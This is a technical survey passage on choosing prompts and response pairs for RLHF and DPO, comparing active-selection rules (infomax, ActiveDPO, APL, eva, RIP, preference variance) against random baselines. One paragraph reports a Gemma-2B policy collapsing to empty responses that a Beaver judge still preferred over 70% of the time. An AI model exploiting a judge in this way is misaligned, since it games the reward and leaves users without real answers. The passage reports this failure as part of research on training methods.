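Much of the evidence for active learning in RLHF comes from methods that choose prompts at random. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew prompts uniformly from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had a small Gemini model write 100 responses to each, and chose two of them for a simulated annotator to compare. Choosing the pairs actively took far fewer labels to reach high performance than choosing them at random. Double Thompson sampling, which draws two of the reward model's estimates at random and takes the best response under each, did better than infomax. Infomax can use labels to learn exactly how bad a poor response is.

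*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by a team that includes some of the same researchers, applies the infomax idea to a policy that keeps learning:

1. Take the next 64 prompts from a randomly ordered set of 200,000.
2. Let the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, write 16 responses to each prompt.
3. Predict the annotator's choice for every pair of responses with 100 versions of the reward model's final layers. Select the pair for which these predictions vary most.
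4. Get a label from a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.
5. Update the reward model and the policy, then continue with the next batch.

One prompt is to classify a comment about foods that contain water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a label shows which one the annotator prefers.

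With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The method chooses which pairs of responses to label and updates the policy between labels, while offline RLHF does neither, so the tenfold reduction reflects both changes. The paper also tests a version that updates continually but picks its two responses at random. It attributes large gains to both changes, but gives the tenfold figure only for the two together. Exploration bonuses also influence which responses are generated or compared, rather than which prompts are used.

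*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing response pairs under the same conditions. For each of roughly 60,000 prompts, 30 open models write a response. A reward model with several versions of its final layers predicts each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule picks two responses, a judge model labels them, and the reward model learns from the result. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives gains in points over the starting model.

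| Rule for choosing the two responses | Average of four tests after DPO | Reward model test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two candidates for the best response (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

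Differences under 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second may be noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison gave worse results than random choice for DPO and made no clear difference for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling also did worse than random choice, because it pairs two good responses, and DPO learns little from a small difference in quality.

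DRTS and DeltaUCB use the same uncertainty estimates to find a good response and a bad one. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. The gain seems to come mostly from the contrast between the two responses, because the last rule in the table did slightly better after DPO without any labels or uncertainty estimates. That rule always marks the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. But it gave the worst reward model of all and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, so the active rules still have a use.

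The label savings are also smaller outside DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match their performance with the complete dataset, and large numbers of random pairs worked well with the two alternatives to DPO. Generating 30 responses for each prompt takes a lot of compute. The study uses every prompt it is given and leaves prompt selection for later work.

### Choosing the prompt and the pair for DPO

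*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses prompts and responses together, as APO does, but measures uncertainty with the policy being trained. It replaces the difference in features in the formula for $b$ with the difference between the gradients of DPO's reward for the two responses. The same texts can therefore be informative for one model and not for another. To test whether this matters, Lin and colleagues instruction-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and trained both on three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other.

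In each round, the method draws 1,000 random prompts and has the policy write three responses to each, which makes 3,000 possible comparisons. It selects 50 of these comparisons for labelling and then trains with DPO. It updates the uncertainty matrix after every pick, so a batch is less likely to fill with near-copies of one comparison. APO's practical version updates the matrix only between batches.

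ActiveDPO gave higher average rewards than random selection with Llama 2 7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3 4B, on summaries and long answers to questions. The other active methods were less reliable. APO's results varied between settings, although Lin and colleagues ran it without generating new responses as the policy changed. APLP, an earlier heuristic for DPO, did well with Gemma but did worse than random selection with Llama 2.

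The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the final responses, using only 100 prompts per task. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to give similar results on very noisy data and to differ less with larger models. In one of their comparisons, the lead had largely disappeared by the last round.

### Random selection in online DPO

The broadest test of active selection against a random baseline is negative. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method based on APLP that also chooses prompts before pairs. They call it active preference learning (APL), and it works in two stages:

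1. Let the current policy write $M$ responses to each prompt in a batch, and estimate how varied its answers are by the entropy $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \log \pi(y^{(m)} \mid x)$. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Among the responses to these prompts, select the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO defines through the policy. (The method eva also uses a reward gap, but to rank prompts.)

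The baseline picks pairs at random and gets the same number of labels. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each run started from an instruction-tuned model and used 10,000 examples. The labels came from DeBERTa (a weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (which specialises in safety) or one of three GPT-5 models. The same judge then measured how often the trained model beat the model it started from. Most of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model had three runs per method. For each method, the table counts the combinations in which it had the higher average win rate.

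| Judge | Comparisons | Random ahead | APL ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the total doesn't prove that random selection is better. The results with GPT-5 judges are more consistent, with random selection ahead by 3 to 19 points in all six comparisons. When GPT-5 itself judged Qwen2.5 7B, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with APL, so active selection brought no improvement over the starting model.

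A high win rate didn't always mean the model had improved. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard tests to detect such failures.

APL did prevent some of these collapses. On harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with random pairs and the Beaver judge, and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With APL, accuracy changed by less than half a point in both cases. But the standard deviations for random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so one or two bad runs out of three could account for each average.

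The protection was also inconsistent. With general instructions and the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. With DeBERTa on the same prompts, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points with APL and gained 1.1 with random pairs. Across the 27 comparisons, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random selection and in three with APL. This difference is a reason to test APL further as a safeguard for fragile models, but a judge that doesn't reward empty answers would address the problem more directly.

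One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The difference is less than three minutes on one graphics processor, which could be cheaper than a few labels from a medical expert. The extra expense would be acceptable if APL reduced the number of labels needed, but it didn't in these experiments.

### Why the results differ

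Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need little steering after pretraining and that their own responses already provide varied comparisons, which would make random pairs informative enough. This fits the contrast with the older GPT-2 experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation. If nearly all pairs were equally useful, APL should have tied with random selection, but it lost every time with GPT-5 judges, so it must have selected pairs that were worse than average.

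Its first stage may be part of the cause, because entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem produces varied answers even if the reward model can predict exactly which ones people like. The formula also sums the loss over tokens without dividing by the length of the response, so a prompt with 200-token answers and an average loss of 1 per token gets an entropy of 200, while one with 50-token answers and an average loss of 2 gets 100. The rule may therefore favour prompts that call for long answers and narrow the range of tasks, as many filters for instruction tuning do.

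The second stage can also choose pairs that teach little. Let $m$ be the difference in DPO's reward between the preferred response and the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to

$$1 - \sigma(m).$$

This factor is 0.05 if the policy already ranks a pair correctly with $m = 3$, and 0.95 if it ranks the pair wrongly with $m = -3$. Pairs with large differences are useful early in training, when the policy ranks many of them wrongly. Later, it is likely to rank most of them correctly, so the updates become small. Lin and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why APLP did well in the first round with Llama 2 and badly afterwards.

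The same reasoning may explain why large gaps helped in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A separate reward model predicted the gaps, and the dataset was complete before DPO began. At that point the policy was identical to its reference model, so $m$ was zero and the factor was one half for every pair. The pairs also came from 30 models of very different ability, which made real gaps in quality easier to find than among several answers from one policy.

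A developer who trains a separate reward model has more reason to label uncertain comparisons than one who uses DPO. Das and colleagues reported the largest reduction in labels needed for reward model accuracy, which their uncertainty measure targets. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, infomax did at least as well as random choice for training a reward model but clearly worse for DPO.

The studies also used different amounts of data. Das and colleagues trained their Gemma-2b reward models on 2,000 labels, and Lin and colleagues added 50 in each round, while Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples. With more labels, a random sample leaves fewer gaps for an active method to fill.

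In these experiments, classifiers, reward models and language models labeled the policies' new responses in place of human annotators. Google's simulators add random variation to their choices, but every simulated rater shares the same underlying reward. The experiments therefore reveal little about whether these methods can distinguish a lack of evidence from real disagreement between people.

These studies also rarely isolate the choice of prompts. APO selected from existing response pairs, so choosing a pair also meant choosing its prompt, but the responses didn't come from a policy that changed during training. ActiveDPO and APL used such a policy but selected prompts and responses together. A direct test would keep the rule for choosing responses fixed and compare prompts selected for uncertainty with random ones.

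## The reward gap as a sign of a good or a bad prompt

Two methods, eva and RIP, come closer to testing the choice of prompts on its own. In their main experiments with DPO, both make preference pairs as Dong and colleagues did, from the best and the worst of several sampled responses. What they change is the set of prompts, and both choose it partly by the reward gap:

$$g(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i).$$

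eva favours prompts with a large gap, on the grounds that the policy has more to learn from them. RIP throws those prompts out, on the grounds that a clear prompt doesn't produce such uneven answers. Both report large gains, and their main experiments even use the same reward model, ArmoRM.

### eva: a large gap as room to improve

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, describe training as a game between a creator, which supplies prompts, and a solver, which answers them. The creator looks for prompts on which the solver has high regret, meaning that its reward falls far short of what the best possible policy $\pi^*$ would get:

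$$\text{Regret}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)].$$

Nobody knows exactly which prompts users will send later, so the aim is a policy whose regret stays small even on the worst mix of prompts. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. A prompt creator that selects for high regret rather than low reward also avoids prompts that no policy could answer well, because both their reward and their regret are low.

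The best possible policy is unknown, so eva uses the best sampled response in its place. For DPO, it also replaces the solver's average reward with the reward of its worst sampled response, so the estimate of regret becomes the reward gap. This estimate can miss prompts with high regret. For example, if every sampled answer to the question about South Africa's president names Jacob Zuma, the gap is close to zero.

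One round of eva goes like this:

1. Let the current policy answer every prompt in the set, score the answers and compute each gap.
2. Draw prompts with probability proportional to the gap, so that a gap of 0.4 makes a prompt twice as likely as a gap of 0.2.
3. Have a language model write variations on the drawn prompts, either making them more demanding or moving to a related topic.
4. Let the policy answer the resulting prompts, pair the best and worst answers, and update the policy with DPO.

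In the main experiment, a first round of ordinary DPO on 10,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset raised Gemma-2-9B from 41.3 to 51.6 on Arena-Hard. The table compares ways of choosing prompts for a second round.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.0 |
| New UltraFeedback prompts | 59.8 | 8.64 | 55.7 |
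| Old prompts, drawn by gap | 55.3 | 8.69 | 54.2 |
| Old prompts, largest gaps only | 56.1 | 8.68 | 54.1 |
| Variations, drawn uniformly | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.4 |
| Variations, drawn by reward variance | 54.8 | 8.66 | 54.6 |
| Variations, drawn by the inverse of the gap | 52.3 | 8.64 | 53.8 |
| Variations, drawn by gap (eva) | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |

Most of eva's 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard with DPO comes from training for another round on fresh prompts, since new UltraFeedback prompts gave 8.2. eva matches that result without needing more UltraFeedback prompts. The effect of the gap itself is the 2.6-point lead over uniform variations. Yu and colleagues give 95% intervals of about two points either way for their own Arena-Hard scores, so a lead of that size from single runs is uncertain. The poor result for the inverted measure is stronger evidence that the gap matters. On AlpacaEval 2, the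 second round changed little, whichever prompts it used.

eva beat new UltraFeedback prompts by more with other training methods. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, it scored 60.7 on Arena-Hard against 54.6. A separate test found the same dependence on the algorithm. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, wrote variations on all their prompts first and then added the 10,000 with the largest gaps. With DPO, this did no better on Arena-Hard than adding 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts: 31.4 against 35.0 for Llama 3 8B, and 56.0 against 56.4 for Gemma. With SimPO it did better for both models, by 4.1 and 7.5 points.

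The reward variance result is hard to reconcile with eva's explanation. Variance and gap both measure how far apart the rewards are, yet choosing prompts by variance did worse than choosing uniformly on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Doubling every difference in reward doubles the gap but quadruples the variance, so sampling by variance concentrates on the most extreme prompts. That can't fully explain the result, because taking only the largest gaps and then writing variations still gave 59.5. A version that used the difference between the best and second-best response scored 60.0, although that difference shows whether one answer stands out and is a poor measure of overall spread. Either the variance result is partly noise, in which case the lead over uniform choice may be too, or something other than spread makes these prompts useful.

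eva also changes the mix of tasks. Over three rounds, its prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding, and Gemini 1.5's average rating of their complexity rose from 2.90 to 3.98 out of 5. This may help to explain why Arena-Hard, with its difficult prompts, improved much more than AlpacaEval 2.

### RIP: a large gap as a sign of a vague prompt

RIP stands for Rejecting Instruction Preferences. It keeps a prompt only if its rejected response $y_l$ and its gap meet three conditions:

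$$r(x, y_l) \ge \tau_1, \qquad \text{length}(y_l) \ge \tau_2, \qquad g(x) \le \tau_3.$$

The conditions follow from the assumption of Yu and colleagues that unclear prompts lead to poor and uneven responses, since the model has to guess what the user wants. (One appendix table prints the gap condition with the sign reversed, but the definition, the description of the best run and the tests of single conditions all favour small gaps.)

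They applied this to 20,000 prompts from WildChat, with 64 responses to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and set every cut-off at the median. Of these prompts, 4,538 passed, compared with the 2,500 (an eighth) that would have passed if the conditions were unrelated, so the conditions overlap. Part of the overlap is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from the rejected reward. For example, if the best answers to two prompts both score 0.17 and the gaps are 0.03 and 0.07, the worst answers score 0.14 and 0.10.

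Training on the 4,538 prompts instead of all 20,000 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4 to 57.8, the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1, and the WildBench score from 41.5 to 45.6. A larger pool filtered down to 20,000 prompts gave 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gain. Longer answers don't explain it either, since answers averaged 2,048 characters with RIP and 2,134 without. The reward model does seem to matter, because the gains were smaller when Llama 3.1 405B scored the responses instead of ArmoRM: AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.1 to 44.3 and the other two tests by 1.4 points each.

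RIP also worked on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, for which it kept 17,725 of 40,000 prompts. Training on these instead of all 40,000 raised AlpacaEval 2 by 13.4 points to 67.7, Arena-Hard by 12.4 points to 82.9 and WildBench by 3.5 points to 58.8. Using the 8B model's responses to choose the prompts gave 64.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so filtering with a small model can keep much of the gain.

HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 prompts, each with two responses that people rated. Training on half of the prompts raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.2 to 34.6, on Arena-Hard from 26.8 to 35.0, and on WildBench from 37.1 to 39.5. But the settings listed for this run include only a minimum length for the rejected response, so these gains are not evidence about the reward gap. In a separate validation test on the same data, small gaps did slightly better than large ones.

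The length condition can remove good prompts that need only short answers. On WildChat, it dropped prompts whose worst answer was under 1,878 characters. Every sensible answer to the question about South Africa's president is shorter than that, so RIP would drop the question however clear it is. The dropped prompts included 646 that asked for a very short reply to a message.

Self-RIP gives the model eight of the surviving prompts as examples and has it write similar tasks. It then removes near-duplicates and filters the rest a second time, using only the reward and length conditions. This reached 60.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 49.1 when the examples came from unfiltered WildChat and no filter followed. Without the second filter, Self-RIP's AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 53.6, but its scores rose on Arena-Hard (from 42.1 to 43.7) and WildBench (from 42.5 to 44.8). Both eva and Self-RIP report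 gains from writing new prompts, although eva starts from prompts with large gaps and Self-RIP from prompts with small ones.

### Instruction-tuning filters on preference data

Yu and colleagues also applied several instruction-tuning filters to the same 20,000 prompts. They gave the preferred response to any filter that needed one, so instruction-following difficulty (IFD) and perplexity did not use the rejected response. InsTag used neither response.

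| Filter | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Language model rates the prompt from 0 to 5 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag, number of tags | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag, variety of tags | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| IFD | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| High perplexity | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Word overlap between the two responses | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
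| RIP | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

None of the instruction-tuning filters raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, but all of them raised scores on WildBench, and all but IFD did so on Arena-Hard. Filtering by the language model's ratings scored within half a point of RIP on WildBench.

These comparisons again lack a random sample of the same size, but the appendix includes one in its validation scores, which are average ArmoRM rewards on 470 prompts. Training on a random 10,000 prompts gave 0.1820, and training on all 20,000 gave 0.1830. The best settings for the two InsTag rules, IFD and perplexity ranged from 0.1826 to 0.1835, while RIP reached 0.1898. The older filters were hardly better than random selection on this measure, which favors RIP because RIP also filters by ArmoRM rewards.

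The model wrote the responses in this experiment itself, so few of them were likely to be difficult in the sense IFD measures. DPO also learns from the contrast between the two responses in a pair, which a score of the preferred response alone can't detect. For example, the value of a preferred answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa depends on whether the rejected one names Jacob Zuma or gives the same name in different words. The word-overlap filter, which compares both responses, was the only alternative that didn't lower the AlpacaEval 2 score.

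### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, side with eva in favouring prompts whose responses differ, but they measure the difference in another way. They convert the rewards of $n$ responses into Bradley-Terry probabilities for every ordered pair and take the variance:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \Big(\sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

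The mean is one half because every pair appears in both orders. Suppose five responses have rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Eight of the 20 ordered pairs involve the poor response, and the preference variance is 0.058. With rewards of 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, the variance is 0.087, although the gap is still 2. If the poor response in the first example scored $-100$ instead of 0, the gap would rise to 102, but the preference variance would rise only to 0.10. One extreme score therefore can't dominate a ranking by preference variance as it can a ranking by gap.

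The theoretical argument is that prompts with low preference variance can't change the policy much. Guo and colleagues state a bound on the gradient of the DPO loss for one prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C \cdot \text{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}.$$

Here $C$ depends on $\beta$, on the length of the responses and on the model's sensitivity to its parameters, and $\text{PVar}_\theta$ uses the reward that DPO defines through the policy. The cube root makes the bound loose, since the variance must fall to an eighth of its value for the bound to halve. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high variance doesn't guarantee that the update will be large or useful.

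A more serious problem is that the bound can't hold as stated for pairs that an outside judge has labelled. At the start of training, the policy is identical to its reference model, so its own reward is zero for every response and $\text{PVar}_\theta$ is zero for every prompt. The bound then implies that DPO could never start learning, but it does, because the labels specify which response to prefer.

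A second theorem allows for an outside reward model by adding error terms to the variance, one of which is twice the largest difference between that model's scores and the policy's own reward. If the reward model's scores for a prompt differ by 2, this term is at least 2 at the start of training, while preference variance can't exceed 0.25. Going from no variance to the maximum then raises the bound by at most 4%, so the mathematics gives little reason to choose prompts by preference variance. DPO's loss doesn't include the outside reward, so a pair with a reward gap of 0.01 can move the policy as much at first as a pair with a gap of 3. A better argument for choosing pairs with large gaps is that their labels are more likely to be right.

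The experiments are more useful because the main ones include a random half of the prompts as a baseline. Guo and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the highest-variance half, the lowest-variance half, or a random half. The high-variance half beat the random half by a small margin in every setting. With UltraFeedback prompts, its lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was 1.3 points for Llama and 0.2 for Mistral. With prompts that real users had typed into Chatbot Arena, the leads were 2.6 and 3.4 points. On Arena-Hard, the leads ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points across the four combinations of model and prompt set.

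On two other datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance beat training on the half with the largest reward gaps. The margin was 0.4 to 2.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 across all three sizes of reward model. This comparison did not include a random half. On HH-RLHF, the half with the largest gaps also scored below the half with the lowest preference variance for two of the three reward models. A large gap may be of little use if it depends on a single bad response.

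Guo and colleagues also report that a model trained on 10% of UltraFeedback, chosen by preference variance, scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2, against 32.5 for one trained on the full set. They call UltraFeedback's preference labels human annotations, but according to *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 supplied them. The comparison also lacks a random 10% subset, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on less data.

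### How much of RIP's gain comes from the gap

Most of the disagreement with eva disappears because little of RIP's improvement comes from its gap condition. With only the reward and length conditions, RIP kept 6,762 prompts and scored 57.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Adding the gap condition removed another 2,224 prompts and raised the score to 57.8, accounting for 0.7 points of RIP's 9.4-point gain. It also added 0.8 points on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on WildBench.

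The gap was also the weakest sign of a bad prompt. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both rated 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts as low quality. That share fell to 10.4% after filtering by the rejected response's reward, 13.9% after filtering by its length, and 17.7% after filtering by the gap. Using all three filters together reduced it to 8.9%. Many of the bad prompts were scraps of film scripts or stories with no request. The model tends to answer those briefly and badly, which the reward and length filters detect directly.

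RIP is therefore mainly evidence for choosing prompts whose worst answer is still long and fairly good. eva's experiments don't contradict this. Ye and colleagues got an Arena-Hard score of 58.5 when they drew prompts in proportion to their average reward, 57.5 when they drew them uniformly, and 56.7 when they favoured low averages. Pre-PPO does favour low-reward prompts, but it is a method for a different training algorithm. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the mean reward of sampled responses as a measure of a prompt's difficulty, so the level of the rewards has a meaning separate from their spread.

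Even so, the gap had some effect when used alone. The half of WildChat with the smallest gaps scored 0.1854 on validation, compared with 0.1799 for the half with the largest gaps and 0.1820 for the random 10,000 prompts. Some of this difference must come from the link between small gaps and good rejected responses, but its direction is the opposite of eva's.

If the harm comes from very bad rejected responses, a developer could keep every prompt and choose a less extreme response to reject. Yu and colleagues tried this, rejecting the response at the 25th percentile instead of the worst one. The AlpacaEval 2 score didn't improve, but Arena-Hard rose by 2.8 points and WildBench by 3.0, more than half of RIP's gain on each. They conclude that a large gap is more a sign of a bad prompt than of a bad pair, but the Arena-Hard and WildBench results suggest that the pairing causes a good part of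 the harm.

### Raw prompts, curated prompts and rewritten ones

Differences in their data could reconcile the two methods, but the experiments don't fit this explanation neatly. WildChat consists of whatever people typed into a chatbot, so many of its large gaps may come from vague prompts. UltraFeedback is curated, so a large gap there is more likely to mean that a task is difficult but learnable.

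| Study | Prompts | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | UltraFeedback, rewritten | large gap |
| Huang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | large gap |
| Guo and colleagues | UltraFeedback | high preference variance, slightly |
| Guo and colleagues | Chatbot Arena users | high preference variance |
| He and colleagues | ShareGPT, then UltraFeedback | low score variance |
| Yu and colleagues | WildChat users | small gap |

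Preference variance produced larger gains on Chatbot Arena than on UltraFeedback. It should have failed on Chatbot Arena if raw prompts were the reason for RIP's result. But Chatbot Arena's prompts might be less noisy than WildChat's, and nobody has measured both in the same way.

He and colleagues are the exception on the curated side. They collected five responses per prompt from different language models and had a judge score each from 0 to 9. Prompts with low score variance led to better models than prompts with high variance. In their final recipe, with the number of pairs held at 14,000, choosing low-variance prompts raised the average over five tests from 44.6 to 45.7. But variance across different models partly reflects differences in quality between those models rather than how much one policy's answers vary. Low variance may also select for high scores, because responses that all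 score 8 or 9 can't vary much. The same study found that pairs with a high-scoring preferred response worked much better, which also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from low variance and how much from high scores.

The number of responses also differs. With normally distributed rewards, the expected gap between the best and worst responses is about 2.3 standard deviations for five responses and 4.7 for 64. The worst of 64 is more likely to be a rare failure, so a large gap in RIP's data may be a weaker sign of how the policy usually performs. This can't be the whole explanation, since RIP also improved the validation score with only eight responses, though by less.

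Rewriting the prompts may matter more. Answers to the prompt "improve this code", which doesn't say what to improve, will vary for reasons the policy can't learn from. If eva draws this prompt, it may add a constraint, such as using less memory, that makes the prompt clearer as well as harder. eva could then benefit from large-gap prompts that would do harm if left unchanged. Drawing by gap gave 55.3 with the old prompts and 60.1 with variations on them, which partly fits this explanation, but there was no random draw of old prompts for comparison. Huang and colleagues do make such a comparison on UltraFeedback. Training on the 40% of existing pairs with the largest gaps beat training on a random 40%, so large gaps can help even without rewriting.

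### Different reasons for the same gap

A gap of a given size can have at least three causes. The prompt may be vague, the policy may get the task right only some of the time, or the reward model may be wrong. In one pair that Huang and colleagues found, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's probabilities favoured the correct one by 5.5. Ranking by gap would put this pair near the top. *Less is More* (2025) reports that pairs with the largest gap under one strong reward model could be near-ties under another that performs about as well on a standard test. eva's gains on AlpacaEval 2 grew with the quality of the reward model, as one would expect if reward-model errors cause some of the gaps.

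To avoid such errors, Huang and colleagues subtract a second gap, the one in the policy's own reward:

$$M(x, y_w, y_l) = \big|r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big| - \big|\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big|.$$

A pair scores highly if its two responses differ clearly in the reward model's scores but not yet in the policy's own reward. In the example, $M$ is $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, below the dataset's average of 1.3. Choosing 40% of the pairs this way beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends small gaps in the policy's own reward, not the reward model's, so it doesn't contradict eva.

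Vague prompts are harder to distinguish from difficult prompts that a model can learn from. Yu and colleagues accept that prompts with a large reward gap are not necessarily low quality. Many of those they examined were short technical requests, for which a more precise answer may be a real improvement.

Whether an unsafe request counts as a good prompt depends on how the gap is interpreted. Guo and colleagues use "How to hack a computer?" to illustrate high preference variance, because the answers range from harmful help to a proper refusal. By their reasoning, this is an ideal prompt, since the policy can learn to prefer refusing. RIP removed every prompt that its checks had marked as potentially unsafe, 12.3% of the pool, mostly because refusals are short and score poorly. Yu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this could make the model safer, but it could also leave the model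 with no training in refusing.

### An experiment that would decide

The reward gap is the difference between the rewards of a prompt's best and worst responses, so an experiment can't vary the gap alone, but it can hold either reward fixed. A developer could use one policy and one reward model to sample and score the same number of responses to each prompt from WildChat and UltraFeedback, then make two comparisons within each pool. The first would match prompts by the reward of their worst response, so that a larger gap means a higher reward for the best one. The second would match prompts by the reward of their best response, so that a larger gap means a lower reward for the worst one. Each comparison would need a random sample of the same size, several runs, responses of similar length and a final judge unrelated to the reward model.

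If large gaps are harmful only in the second comparison, the harm comes from bad rejected responses, and RIP doesn't need its gap condition. If they are harmful in both, Yu and colleagues are right about the gap itself. If they help in both, eva's rule should work on existing prompts, with no need to write new ones. Matching by reward is imperfect because rewards for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but RIP's cut-off for rejected rewards already relies on comparing them across prompts.

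People could test for vagueness by adding the missing details to a sample of large-gap prompts and having the policy answer again. The gap should shrink where the policy had been guessing and mostly remain where the prompt is difficult. Training separately on the original and clarified prompts would show whether eva's gains come from choosing large-gap prompts or from repairing them.

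## Prompt numbers, prompt diversity and low-reward prompts

A developer who knows how to rank prompts still has to decide how many to use. On a fixed budget, every extra response to one prompt leaves less for other prompts. The best balance between the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt depends on whether the responses will train a reward model or the policy.

### One more prompt or one more response

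Suppose a developer estimates a policy's average reward from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. Average rewards differ between prompts with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and rewards for the same prompt differ with variance $\sigma_r^2$. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nK}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. If both variances are 1 and the budget is 1,000 responses, the two terms sum to 0.002 with 1,000 prompts and one response each, and to 0.005 with 250 prompts and four responses each.

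One response per prompt is therefore best when prompts cost nothing. If each new prompt costs $c_p$ and each response $c_r$, the best number of responses is roughly

$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r} \cdot \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right\},$$

as Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive. Their $c_p$ is the computation needed to read a prompt, but the algebra also works if it includes paying someone to write one. With equal variances, a prompt that costs nine times as much as a response should get three responses. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) derives a rule from the same two ratios for instruction tuning.

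These formulas describe how precisely a sample estimates an average, not how much a model learns from that sample. For example, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt with only one response, because GRPO works by comparing responses to the same prompt.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared adding questions with adding solutions per question. They trained reward models on mathematics questions, with each solution labelled right or wrong. One series used all 11,000 questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. A set of 55,000 solutions could therefore contain 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each or 1,375 questions with 40. As a test, each reward model then picked the best of 4 or 64 new solutions to a problem. For the same number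 of solutions, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question, and the difference was larger when picking from 64.

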